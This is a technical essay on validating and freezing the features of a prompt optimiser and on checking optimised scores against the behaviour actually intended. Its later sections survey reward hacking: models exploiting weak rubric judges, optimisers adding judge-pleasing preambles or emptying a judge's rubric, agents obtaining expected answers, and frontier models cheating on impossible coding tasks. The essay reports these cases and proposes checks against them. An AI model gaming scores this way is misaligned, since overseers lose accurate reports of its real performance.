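2. Have the optimiser model define five feature sets from the other 20 prompts and their scores.
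3. Choose between these sets by cross-validation on the 20 prompts.
4. Fit the surrogate to the 20 prompts and predict the scores of the five set aside.
5. Repeat for the other groups, then compare the average squared error with that of predicting the average score.

With ReElicit's settings, this takes about 100 extra calls to the optimiser model and no new trials. The test can't use the current feature set, because the hidden scores may have influenced it. Each group will also produce different features, so the result measures how well the method of defining features works, not whether any particular set is reliable.

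Even then, information about a hidden prompt can leak, because later prompts contain phrases from earlier successful ones and the other 20 may include near-copies of it. Hiding whole families of related prompts would help, but after a few rounds every prompt may be related to every other.

### Forecasting the next batch

Prompts that the target model has not run yet have no scores to leak. Before each batch, a script should rate the finished prompts on the current features, record the surrogate's forecast for each, and only then start the trials. The forecast must use the prompts' actual ratings, because the finished text never matches the target ratings exactly. This test takes almost no extra work, and it is the one of the four tests that most closely matches how the optimiser uses its features.

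A simple summary of the results is:

skill = 1 − Σ(score − forecast)² / Σ(score − baseline)²

The baseline is the average of all earlier scores. A skill of 1 means the forecasts are perfect, and a skill of zero or less means the features predict no better than this average. Since a whole batch can improve for reasons unrelated to the features, such as a copied phrase, the operator should also check whether the forecasts rank the prompts within each batch correctly.

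One batch of five prompts is too small to judge the features, because the correlation between forecasts and scores would have to exceed 0.88 to be significant at the 5% level. Five batches give 25 forecasts, and after subtracting each batch's average, the correlation has to exceed about 0.43. Noise in the scores makes even this threshold hard to reach. In the earlier illustration, where true accuracy varied by 2 points and sampling noise by 3.1, forecasts from perfect features would have a correlation of only 0.54 with the measured scores and would pass the test about 70% of the time. Failing the test after five batches is therefore a reason to suspect the features, but it doesn't prove they are useless.

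A pass does not rule out item overfitting or metric error, because every batch faces the same questions and the same metric.

### Shuffling the scores

The operator can also measure how well the whole procedure does when the scores are unrelated to the prompts. The program randomly reassigns the existing scores among the prompts, then has the optimiser model define features, rate the prompts and choose a set as usual. The resulting cross-validation error shows how far selection alone can lower the error. If the real scores give a lower error than each of 19 shuffles, the result is significant at the 5% level. Each shuffle takes about ten calls with ten prompts and about 20 calls with 25 prompts.

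The operator has to shuffle the scores before the features are defined. If the operator keeps the existing features and shuffles only afterwards, the features will nearly always predict the real scores better than the shuffled ones, because they were made to fit the real scores. The requests must again leave out the current feature set. Related prompts can distort the result because they tend to have similar scores, and the shuffle removes this similarity. The features may then predict the real scores better only because they identify families of prompts.

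### A study with a fixed list of features

Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, avoided the leak by fixing their features in advance. A program measured 124 properties of each prompt's wording, such as sentence length and the share of verbs. The researchers started with 100 pairs of definitions that explain to a model how to tell functional software requirements from non-functional ones. A language model rewrote each pair 90 times, each time aiming to lower, keep or raise one of 30 properties. Five other models then classified 625 requirements with each of the 9,000 prompts.

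In cross-validation, the best statistical model explained 38–42% of the variation in performance. Motger and colleagues used 500 random shuffles to confirm that this was not due to chance. The result is much more trustworthy than a similar figure from re-elicited features, because no model used the scores to define the features.

But the 40% probably overstates how well the features would predict an entirely new prompt. The cross-validation split the 90 versions of each definition between training and test data, so the statistical model had usually been trained on about 80 of them when it predicted the rest. It could partly identify the original definition from its wording and predict the usual score for versions of that definition. Keeping all versions of a definition in one group would show how much of the 40% remains.

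Motger and colleagues also advise writers to break up long lists and compound nouns, because prompts with many of them did worse. This advice depends on the lists and nouns causing the worse results, which their regression cannot establish. A definition full of compound nouns may be worse for other reasons. Comparing the lowered and raised versions of the same definition would be a better test, and they already have the data.

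### Changing one feature and rescoring

To test whether a feature affects the score, the operator has a model change only that feature in an existing prompt, then runs both versions on the same items. For the sarcasm task, the model could remove an instruction to consider the speaker's intent.

Models often fail to make such edits cleanly. In the study by Motger and colleagues, only 31% of the targeted properties moved in the intended direction both when the model tried to lower them and when it tried to raise them. Some couldn't move any further. For example, a one-sentence definition can't have fewer sentences. The operator should therefore rate both versions on all features, without telling the rating model which is which, and discard any edit that missed its target or changed something else.

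Small changes in wording can also change the score, as Yang and colleagues found with their variations on "Let's think step by step". A control edit that rewords the same sentence without changing the feature measures this effect. The feature matters only if changing it has a clearly larger effect than rewording.

If the operator removes a feature from the top-scoring prompt and compares the new score with the old one, the score will probably fall even if the feature does nothing, because the old score was partly luck. The operator should therefore run both versions on validation items that were not used to choose the prompt. It is also best to test the feature on several prompts, adding it to some and removing it from others, because a feature that helps one prompt may do nothing in another.

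The smallest average effect this design can detect is about 4 points at best, assuming five prompts, 250 items and a quarter of the results changing. It takes ten runs of the target model, or 15 with control edits, which is half the budget of a whole ReElicit run. If each trial is an experiment on real users, most teams will only be able to test the one or two features that drive the search. A feature that predicts scores but fails this test can still help rank finished prompts, though the optimiser should stop using it as a target for new ones.

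## Freezing the feature set: what to fix, when, and what it costs

Forecasts can show whether the features predict the scores of new prompts only if the features stay the same long enough. When the optimiser model redefines them after every batch, each feature set is tested on only five new prompts, too few to judge it. Feature freezing means fixing the feature definitions, and the way a model rates prompts on them, from a stated point on. The optimiser can still write new prompts and learn which ratings go with high scores, but it cannot change what the ratings mean.

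### The parts to freeze

The operator can freeze each part of the setup at a different time.

| Part | What goes wrong if it changes during the run | When to freeze it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature definitions | Forecasts from different rounds test different features | Depends on the run |
| Rating instructions and rating model | The same prompt gets a new rating under the same definition | Together with the definitions |
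| Type and settings of the surrogate | Better predictions may come from the surrogate, not the features | Before round 1 |
| Split of the items | Test items may already have influenced the prompts | Before round 1 |
| Metric and any judge model | Scores from different rounds are not comparable | Before round 1 |
| Target model and its settings | Scores from different rounds are not comparable | Before round 1 |

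The surrogate should still learn from new scores. Only its type and settings stay fixed, while the program refits it after each batch.

A prompt's rating can change even when the feature definitions are frozen. ReElicit rates up to ten prompts per request and instructs the model to use the full range from 0 to 1, so a prompt's rating can depend on which other prompts are in the request. A prompt might get 0.9 for clear steps among vague prompts and 0.6 among detailed ones. It is safer to rate each prompt once, on its own, and store the result. With frozen features, only the five seed prompts need extra requests, because ReElicit already rates every draft separately while adjusting it to the target ratings.

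The target model is on the list because the same text can help one model and harm another. In *Code-to-Harness*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave language models advice on finding the lowest point of an unknown function. On ten test functions, a hand-written hint cut the average error of Google's Gemini Flash from 64.2 to 29.8 but raised the smaller Flash-Lite's from 85.9 to 142.4. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so the operator should choose a dated version where one exists. The operator can detect any large change in the judge's marking by having it mark the same stored answers before and after the run.

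### What freezing cost in ReElicit

One of ReElicit's four ablations kept the first feature set for all five rounds, while the surrogate still learned from each new batch. The table gives the change in final score, in percentage points, pooled over the ten tasks, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Change to ReElicit | Effect on final score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| No revision of drafts | −0.9 ± 0.4 | below 0.001 |
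| Random target ratings instead of guided search | −0.7 ± 0.3 | below 0.001 |
| First feature set frozen | −0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.168 |
| Prompts rated one at a time | −0.2 ± 0.4 | 0.329 |

Freezing the feature set reduced performance only slightly, if at all, on these tasks. The interval runs from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.1. Freezing also saves at least 60 of the roughly 580 calls to the optimiser model in a run, because the program no longer proposes and rates new feature sets.

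The effects of re-elicitation and guided search differ by 0.4 points, with a standard error of roughly 0.3. This difference could be chance, so it does not show that re-elicitation matters less. The average could also hide a task on which new features help a lot, and Lin and colleagues warn against assuming that the pooled figures hold for every task.

The frozen features predicted scores less well than the re-elicited ones, although the comparison favours the re-elicited features because they were defined with access to later scores. Better predictions may also have added little because the drafting step can copy from successful prompts regardless of the features. If an operator prevented this copying, the features would have to carry all the information from the scores, and freezing them early might lower scores by more than 0.3 points.

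The ablation did not measure drift. The final scores come from the same questions that guided the search, so part of the 0.3 points may come from a closer fit to those questions. On new questions, the frozen version could be slightly better or slightly worse. Metric error was also likely to be small, because it is hard to score well on questions with known answers without answering them correctly. A metric like the support company's share of resolved chats is much easier to raise without solving customers' problems, and nobody has run this ablation on such a metric.

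### The case against freezing early

People often don't know what they want from a model until they have read some of its answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this criteria drift. Developers need criteria to grade a model's outputs, but they revise those criteria as they grade. At the support company, nobody would have thought to write "the assistant must not tell the customer that the matter is closed" before seeing an assistant do it. A team that freezes everything on the first day therefore keeps its early misunderstandings.

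An optimiser can also learn to exploit a target that never changes. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's parameters to raise a reward. For questions without a single correct answer, developers often score answers with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A judge model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical and science questions with fixed rubrics, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on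 science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge reached its best score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Both judges used the same rubrics, so the growing exploitation came mainly from the weak judge's mistakes rather than from keeping the rubrics fixed. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. An operator can split such criteria before freezing the metric.

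The stronger judge solved only part of the problem. With that judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but those who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics did not cover those faults well, and no judge can correct for a criterion that is missing from the rubric.

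### Rubrics that change during training

Some researchers respond by letting the rubric change. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write research reports. Before training, a language model searched the web for each question and wrote a first set of criteria, which applied throughout training. At each training step, a language model compared several new answers to the same question and wrote further criteria. Some rewarded strengths that the rubric had missed, and others penalised tricks, such as copying long passages from sources to make the citations look precise. The program dropped any new criterion on which all the answers scored the same, and kept those on which the scores varied most.

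Without the changing criteria, average performance on three benchmarks was up to two points lower, and the gap grew as training went on. The benchmarks have their own rubrics, which people wrote or checked, so the gain was not just a higher score on the changed criteria. But Shao and colleagues did not measure how often the model exploited its rubric with and without the changes. They attribute the gain to new knowledge the model found while searching. The study is therefore good evidence that changing a rubric can improve a model, but only indirect evidence that doing so prevents exploitation.

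Starting with a better rubric can also help. In a shorter comparison of fixed rubrics, criteria based on web searches gave an average of 56.7 points across four benchmarks, against 54.8 for one general rubric used for every question. This gain is about as large as the gain from changing the criteria during training, although the two experiments used different training lengths and benchmarks.

Other systems keep more of the rubric fixed. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs a rubric's defects before training begins, in effect freezing it afterwards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) keeps the same list of criteria but omits a random subset at each step, so that the model cannot rely on one template that satisfies them all. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes StitchCUDA, which pairs the rubric with a test of whether the model's program works, so that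 meeting the rubric only superficially earns no reward.

A prompt optimiser that tries 30 prompts puts much less pressure on a fixed metric than training that changes a model's weights over hundreds or thousands of steps. Exploitation should therefore develop more slowly, but the support example shows it could still happen within three rounds if the metric has an easy loophole.

### Revising the features is different from revising the metric

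The results on rubrics apply to the metric rather than to features, because a rubric determines what earns a reward and features only predict it. Suppose the support company adds a rubric criterion that takes away credit when the assistant tells a customer that the matter is closed. Prompts that make the assistant say this lose their advantage. If the optimiser model instead adds a feature with the same wording, the surrogate learns that such prompts score well, and the optimiser writes more of them.

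Changing the features therefore cannot close a loophole in the metric. Criteria drift, in which people's idea of a good answer changes, is also mainly a reason to revise the metric. The main reason to revise the features is that the first set is based on only five scores.

The features act as a target in one limited way. Keeping the draft whose ratings are closest to the target ratings can favour text that sounds like clear step-by-step guidance but doesn't make the target model give any. Redefining the feature would not fix this, so the remedy is to change the feature in a prompt and check whether the target model's behaviour changes.

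People, not the optimiser model, should decide when to revise the metric, because the optimiser's task is to raise the score and an easier metric would raise it too. If staff find a fault, they should stop the run and write the new rule before they calculate which prompts it favours. They can then apply the rule to all the stored answers without running new trials. In a ReElicit run with 250 questions, that means re-marking as many as 7,500 answers. Mixing old and new scores would make the surrogate learn from the change of metric as well as from the prompts. Staff should look for faults in the feedback or validation answers, not in the final set.

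Freezing the features can hide evidence of drift. In the support example, the new feature name "discourages follow-up" was the clearest warning that the metric had gone wrong. If the operator had frozen "gives clear steps" in round 1, the closing lines could still have spread, but no feature would have described them. The operator can keep this warning by asking the optimiser model for a new feature set after each batch and recording it without using it in the search. This takes one extra call per round, and someone has to read the recorded features.

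### Limits short of freezing

An operator can also allow changes but make them smaller or harder to accept. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, apply this idea to the text of the prompt. They start from the observation that optimisers which learn from individual mistakes tend to produce long lists of special cases. One of their examples is a rule for a counting task that tomatoes are vegetables, which is useless for most questions. They define a prompt's inefficiency as:

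inefficiency = length in tokens × (1 − average scope of its rules)

The scope of a rule is the degree to which it is relevant to an average input, from 0 to 1. A long prompt full of narrow rules has a high inefficiency. The system does not calculate this number, because it cannot measure scope directly. Instead, a language model controls the edits in three steps:

1. It sorts each suggested correction into general rules, patches for single cases and matters of style, and keeps only the general rules. A record of earlier accepted rules helps, since a correction that keeps coming up is more likely to be general.
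2. After each rewrite, the program checks whether the prompt has grown by more than 20%, and the model judges whether its rules have become narrower. If either has happened, the model writes an instruction to shorten or generalise the prompt.
3. The next rewrite has to make the necessary correction first, and follows the instruction to shorten or generalise as far as that allows.

Fu and colleagues optimised prompts on puzzles with three objects and tested them on harder versions with five and seven. Depending on the puzzle, the model has to work out the order of the objects or track them as people swap them. The table shows accuracy averaged over four kinds of harder puzzle and four target models, calculated from their results.

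| Method | Accuracy on harder puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| Fixed "think step by step" prompt | 53.3 |
| TextGrad | 53.2 |
| TextGrad with a length penalty | 55.5 |
| TextGrad, choosing from eight rewrites at each step | 57.9 |
| TextReg | 60.2 |

TextGrad, which could see individual answers in this experiment, did no better than the fixed prompt. TextReg beat TextGrad by 7 points, but it makes about twice as many calls to the model that edits the prompt. When TextGrad chose from eight rewrites, which took slightly more calls than TextReg makes, it closed two-thirds of the gap. The regularisation therefore probably adds closer to 2 points than 7.

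A simple length penalty gave about a third of the full gain, so length explains only part of it. In a comparison on seven-object puzzles, TextGrad's prompt grew from 41 tokens to 351 and its accuracy fell from 42.0% to 39.8%. TextReg's prompt grew to 160 tokens and achieved 47.0% accuracy. REVOLVE's final prompt was shorter still, at 131 tokens, but achieved only 43.9%.

The limits lower scores on items like those used in the run. On new three-object puzzles, TextReg scored about 2 points lower than TextGrad on average. A team that tests only on such items would therefore conclude that the regularisation does harm.

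A strict rule for accepting edits can also work well. On school mathematics, Fu and colleagues normally accepted an edit if validation accuracy fell by no more than 1%. When they allowed no fall, each method accepted at most three of its 12 edits. TextGrad averaged 86.8% and 96.4% on two related arithmetic tests under this stricter rule, up from 84.5% and 93.3% under the looser one. Most of the edits it had been accepting were apparently useless or harmful for related problems.

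These results concern prompt text. Fu and colleagues' method also reads individual mistakes, which ReElicit never does, so ReElicit is less likely to write a rule as narrow as one about tomatoes. The length check is still easy to add, for example by rejecting any draft more than 20% longer than the longest seed prompt.

The same approach could limit changes to the features. ReElicit requires at least one meaningful change per proposal, but an operator could instead allow at most one. The operator could also test new features before adopting them. The program would keep searching with the current features, use both the old and the new set to predict the next batch's scores, and switch to the new set only if its predictions were better. A single batch gives a noisy comparison, but unlike the scores used to calculate the cross-validation error, its scores could not have influenced either set.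 Lin and colleagues tested neither limit, so the value of these limits for ReElicit is unknown.

### When to freeze the features

Freezing the features before the first score gives the cleanest test. The designers write the features, or have a model propose them from the task description alone, so no score can influence them. All later prompts then test the same features, but the search cannot use a property that nobody thought of at the start. This option suits teams that already know their task well or need to explain why a prompt works.

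Freezing the features after a few rounds lets the optimiser model learn from some scores first. Waiting makes the definitions depend less on luck, because a useless feature is less likely to match ten scores than five, but it leaves fewer new prompts for testing the frozen features. The table shows this for a run with five rounds of five prompts. The last column gives the smallest correlation between forecasts and scores that would be significant at the 5% level, after subtracting each batch's average.

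| Frozen in | Scores available for the definitions | New prompts left to test them | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5 | 25 | 0.43 |
| Round 2 | 10 | 20 | 0.48 |
| Round 3 | 15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| Round 4 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Round 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.88 |

Round 2 is a sensible time to freeze the features in a run of this length. Compared with freezing at round 1, it doubles the number of scores the definitions are based on and makes the test only slightly harder to pass. If the freeze waited until round 4, a useful set of features would often fail the test.

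A team can also revise the features throughout the run and freeze everything just before the final test. The held-out score is still valid because it depends only on the finished prompt, not on the features used to describe it during the search. But that score doesn't test the features themselves, so the team should not present them as the reason the prompt works.

Wu and colleagues used this approach for a text that tells a language model how to search for the lowest point of a function in 20 tries. During development, an agent repeatedly wrote and tested search programs. The best program had to pass a fixed test on fresh practice problems. The agent then condensed that program and the record of its development into 197 words of advice. The researchers froze this advice, the model and all settings before the final tests.

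On 30 new functions of the kind the agent had practised on, the advice cut Gemini Flash's average error from 69.5 to 36.0 and helped on 27 of them. The average error also fell on three kinds of function that the agent had never practised on, but only one of these improvements remained significant after correction for the three tests. A repeat of the whole process produced a different text of 205 words that worked about as well. A third attempt failed the test on practice problems, so the researchers reported it as a failure and did not treat its text as a result.

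This is a good model for the final stage of a prompt optimiser. The team would check the winning prompt on fresh validation items and use the final set only if the prompt passes. But the study does not show what was lost by freezing the text, because Wu and colleagues did not compare it with a version that kept changing.

Reopening the features on a schedule makes sense when an optimiser runs for months, since customers, products and target models all change. The team should fix the dates in advance, because if it reopens the features whenever a score is disappointing, it will tend to keep feature sets that scored well by luck. At each reopening, the team has to rate all the old prompts again and start a new record of forecasts.

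Most teams should freeze the metric, judge, items and target model before round 1. If they can already name two or three plausible features, they should freeze those then too. Otherwise, they should let the optimiser model revise the features once, after ten scores, and freeze the result. The ReElicit ablation suggests that even freezing after five scores lowers the score by less than a point.

In a longer run, frozen features that show no skill after three batches should be reopened at the next planned date. A five-round run would have only one batch left by then, so it is better to finish with the current features and define new ones for the next run.

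## After the run: checking the score against the intended behaviour

A team can split its items properly, freeze its features and use the final set only once, and still release a prompt that is worse than the one it replaces, because the same metric scores the held-out items. If that metric counts a support chat as resolved whenever the customer stops asking questions, a prompt that discourages questions will gain as much on 500 new problems as it did on the old ones.

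The team therefore needs a second measurement, with different faults from the first. Most research on this problem concerns models whose weights change during training, where the two measurements often rise together at first and then diverge.

### Over-optimisation in trained models

Human ratings are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models to predict which of two answers the gold model would prefer. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

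For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from what the model would normally write. α sets the speed of the early improvement, and β sets the strength of the over-optimisation. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per question, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 samples.

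Proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simplified model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons behind the proxy, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ the spread of true quality. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise the limit. The limit itself rises very slowly with more data. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only 37%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the best achievable gain grew with the data in roughly the predicted way. A team that trains its own judge should therefore not expect extra labels to make it safe to optimise against for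 much longer. (In both studies the gold standard is itself a model, so neither measures what people would have preferred.)

The score also doesn't show when the best point has passed. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model against a weak judge, that judge's score peaked at or just before the end of training, but the score from their panel of stronger models peaked around the middle. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports a similar result in counselling and creative writing, where the reward rose steadily while results on outside benchmarks began to fall.

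### Feedback loops without training

The same thing can happen when no weights change. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 edit college application essays five times each. A second copy of GPT-3.5 scored every version and suggested improvements. The researchers hired 23 people with humanities backgrounds to grade the essays with the same rubric. The model judge gave the edited essays far higher ratings than the human graders did. For the last version, the human ratings fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the humans' ratings kept improving.

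The judge's scores depended heavily on whether it could see the conversation. When the same model graded each essay in isolation, its scores stayed close to those of the human graders. The gap also became statistically insignificant when the author and the judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. An operator can apply the first finding at no cost by showing the judge only the answer it has to mark, without the history of the run.

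GPT-4 had a smaller gap than GPT-3.5, but later results don't support the hope that the problem will fade as models improve. *COBALT* (2026) gave models feedback from incorrect tests while they wrote programs, and even the latest models often abandoned correct behaviour to satisfy it. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) used coding tasks that can be passed only by cheating. Frontier models frequently passed them, and the stronger models generally cheated more.

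Raising a score can also worsen something the score doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment by a different team, led by Alexander Pan, in which a model rewrote tweets to get more engagement and made them more toxic.

### The PROCTOR field report

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of this problem in prompt optimisation. It describes several months of commercial work with optimisers on ten suites of test cases, nine on contracts and legal documents and one on code quality. The work led to PROCTOR, a system in which the models that propose changes to a prompt cannot apply them.

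In one legal task, the target model had to identify clauses that broke a policy and explain the fault. A language model judged whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The optimiser rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed preamble full of terms the judge favoured. The share of accepted explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the target model became no more precise at finding faults. A held-out set would probably have shown the same rise, because the preamble fits any clause.

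The two percentages are hard to compare exactly. None of the suites that score explanations this way has more than 19 cases. With 19 cases or fewer, 23.1% can only be 3 out of 13, while 80.0% is possible only with 5, 10 or 15 cases. Unless Wahi pooled several suites, the number of scored explanations must have changed between the two measurements. The rise is still large, but it may be based on only a dozen or so explanations.

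In another case, an optimiser revising the instructions for a judge that rates code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without ratings, and the scoring program recorded each missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was slightly closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the program selected the placeholder prompt. A person noticed the mistake later. An operator can guard against this by counting unreadable answers as failures and by calculating before the run what score a constant answer would get.

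A program that converted reviewers' comments into labels mislabelled some faulty contracts as acceptable. When the target model correctly reported that one of them lacked required tax clauses, the metric counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt. In some early runs, agents also obtained the expected answers and scored 100% on suites where they scored between 35.3% and 88.9% without them.

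Wahi's best evidence of real improvement comes from the largest suite, with 81 training cases and 19 held-out ones. The training score rose by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, and Wahi argues that gains this similar are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the held-out gain amounts to only two cases out of 19, which could easily be chance even if no case got worse. A language model judged both sets, so we can't infer much about metric error from their agreement.

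Changing the judge's rubric did not help much either. Wahi made four rounds of changes to the code judge's rubric, and none improved its exact agreement with the reference ratings on 54 code repositories. A fifth change had the judge write its reasons before its score, and exact agreement rose from 23 repositories to 28. The original version had matched the reference ratings on 25. Writing the reasons first is easy and worth trying, but a net gain of three repositories is weak evidence that it works.

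By Wahi's count, PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes in about fifty rounds. Six of these had passed a language model's review and then lowered the score, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the emptied rubric, although Wahi reports that the program had selected it and a person caught it.

This is a report by one author about private systems that nobody else can test. Most suites have fewer than 20 cases, each figure comes from a single run, and all the models belong to one family. People rated only 15 of the 54 code repositories, and a model rated the rest. The examples show that these failures happen in practice, but they can't show how often.

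### What prompts share with training and selection

Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares three ways of using a score to change what a system produces. Training changes the model's weights, selection keeps the highest-scoring of several answers, and prompt optimisation changes the instructions. If a judge overrates long answers, training can make the model more verbose, selection can keep the longest answers, and prompt optimisation can add instructions to give more detail.

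Wahi illustrates this with an imaginary model with five possible answers. The best one has a true quality of 0.9 and appears 16% of the time. The scorer gives it 0.80, but gives 0.92 and 1.00 to two poor answers that together appear 4% of the time. The table shows the average result of selecting the highest-scoring answer, which we calculated from Wahi's figures.

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
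|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 |

With a few draws, selection mostly finds the good answer. With many, it nearly always finds one of the overrated ones.

Wahi represents a prompt as a method that can shift answer probabilities only in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. With the same scorer, this method never concentrates on the rare bad answers, and true quality ends at 0.60. When a second scorer overrates a worthless answer that appears half the time, the limited method raises the score from 0.75 to 0.87 while true quality falls from 0.31 to 0.04. Limiting how far a prompt can change the model's behaviour therefore gives little protection if the old prompt already produces the overrated behaviour often.

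A prompt's effect is also hard to limit. Selecting the best of n answers shifts their distribution by a KL divergence of at most ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 2.4 for 30 answers. Limiting the length of an edit gives no such bound, since one added sentence can change nearly every answer. For example, the limit on growth in *TextReg* keeps prompts short but does not guarantee that the target model behaves much as before.

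A misleading instruction also stays in the prompt and affects every later conversation, whereas a single bad selection affects one answer. But staff can read the prompt, compare it with the previous version and restore the old text within minutes, which is much easier than inspecting or undoing a model's retraining.

Some products use an optimised prompt and also select among the answers it produces. For example, a support assistant might write four answers and send the one a judge prefers. The prompt can make an exploit more common, and selection can then increase its share of the answers sent. The team should test the whole system as customers will use it.

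### Learning a hidden judge's preferences

One possible defence is to keep the judge's rubric secret from the optimiser. In *Inverse Rubric Optimization*, Girit, Shor and colleagues (2026) built a testbed that shows how well agents can work around this. An agent writes a prompt for generating poems, another model writes the poems, and a judge scores them against a rubric the agent never sees. Each score uses one label from a fixed budget. At the end, the researchers test the agent's final prompt on new topics.

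They express the result as a share of the possible improvement:

normalised score = (agent's score − score without guidance) / (score with the rubric visible − score without guidance)

In one run, Anthropic's Fable 5 could use up to 1,000 labels to learn a rubric based on Milton's style, the hardest of the five. It tried different kinds of poetry, compared high-scoring and low-scoring poems, and then tested individual features of the prompt. Its first batch averaged 3.3. The final prompt scored 6.19 on new topics, closing 91% of the gap. By our count from the published batch sizes, it used fewer than 500 labels.

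Girit and colleagues picked this run as an illustration, so it may be better than usual. Across the five rubrics, with three runs for each, larger budgets generally led to higher scores. Fable 5 did best with small budgets but did not improve further with the largest one, where it scored about the same as the older Opus 4.6.

In this testbed, learning the judge's preferences is the whole task, so a high score is a success. In a prompt optimiser with a flawed judge, an agent with the same ability would also find the flaws. Keeping the rubric secret is therefore weak protection, at least if the agent sees individual answers and their scores. ReElicit gives its optimiser model only one average per prompt, so that model would probably learn a judge's preferences much more slowly. The testbed cannot show how much harm this learning does, because nobody measured the quality of the poems independently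 of the rubric.

### Checks in order of cost

The easiest check is to have a script calculate a second metric from the stored answers. This works only if the optimiser never receives the metric and nobody uses it to choose prompts during the run. In the support example, every test problem has a known fix, so the script could check whether the chat mentions it. For a live assistant, the company could count customers who write again within a week through any channel. The second metric can be crude, provided it makes different mistakes from the first.

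Answer length is also worth recording. About 90% of the weight in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. The model trained with the stronger judge gave less concise medical answers, and their conciseness score fell by almost three points on a seven-point scale.

Impossible test cases take almost as little work. Wahi discovered their value by accident, when a badly written contract case required the model to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. No sensible analysis would give that answer, so a model that passed the case probably had access to the expected answer. Wahi now plants such cases deliberately and investigates any perfect score. These cases should not count towards the main score, because they reward a wrong answer. A pass is only a reason to investigate, since a bug or a coincidence can also cause it.

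This kind of case detects leaked answers but would miss the preamble that raised the explanation score. To detect metric error, the support company could instead include 20 problems the assistant cannot fix, such as a broken part that needs a technician. An honest assistant would say so and hand the chat to a person. If the metric marks more of these chats as resolved after optimisation, it is counting something other than solved problems. This variant needs no human labels, but nobody has published a test of it.

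A judge from another model family can re-mark the stored answers, which requires only extra model calls. The evidence on how much this reveals is mixed. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025), the same Llama 3.3 judge guided the search and scored the results. When judges from other families re-marked fixed answers from ten of the new method's prompts and ten of a rival's, every judge still preferred the new method. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026) found less transfer. Prompts optimised for a single judge gained between 2.79 and 6.74 points from that judge, while prompts optimised for a group of judges gained 0.99 points when one judge scored them alone and lost 0.78 when another did.

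Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than it seems, because different models make similar mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as the strong one, but both judges erred for the same kinds of reasons, in nearly the same proportions. The second judge should also compare the old and new prompts' answers without seeing the metric's criteria. In the same study, only the judges working without the rubric preferred the original model's medical answers, choosing them on 78.4% of prompts.

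The next step is to test safety-relevant slices, meaning groups of items where a mistake would be especially harmful. For a support assistant, these might include requests for another customer's data or messages from someone in distress. Such chats are rare, so failures on them barely change the average score. If they make up 2% of all chats and the new prompt fails on half of them, the average falls by only one percentage point. The team should write perhaps 100 items for each slice and compare the two prompts on them. Even if a prompt passes all 100, its true failure rate could still be about 3%.

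Human labels cost the most but come closest to the intended behaviour. The graders should not know which prompt produced an answer or how the metric scored it. Pan and colleagues also tested their graders on essays of known quality, assigned three people to each essay, and never showed anyone two versions of the same one. In a much smaller check by Lumer and colleagues, one of the researchers labelled 48 citations from their research agent without seeing the judge's decisions. The judge agreed with the researcher 80% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and was too lenient in seven of the nine disagreements. A judge from another model family also agreed 80% of the time, and was stricter where the two judges differed.

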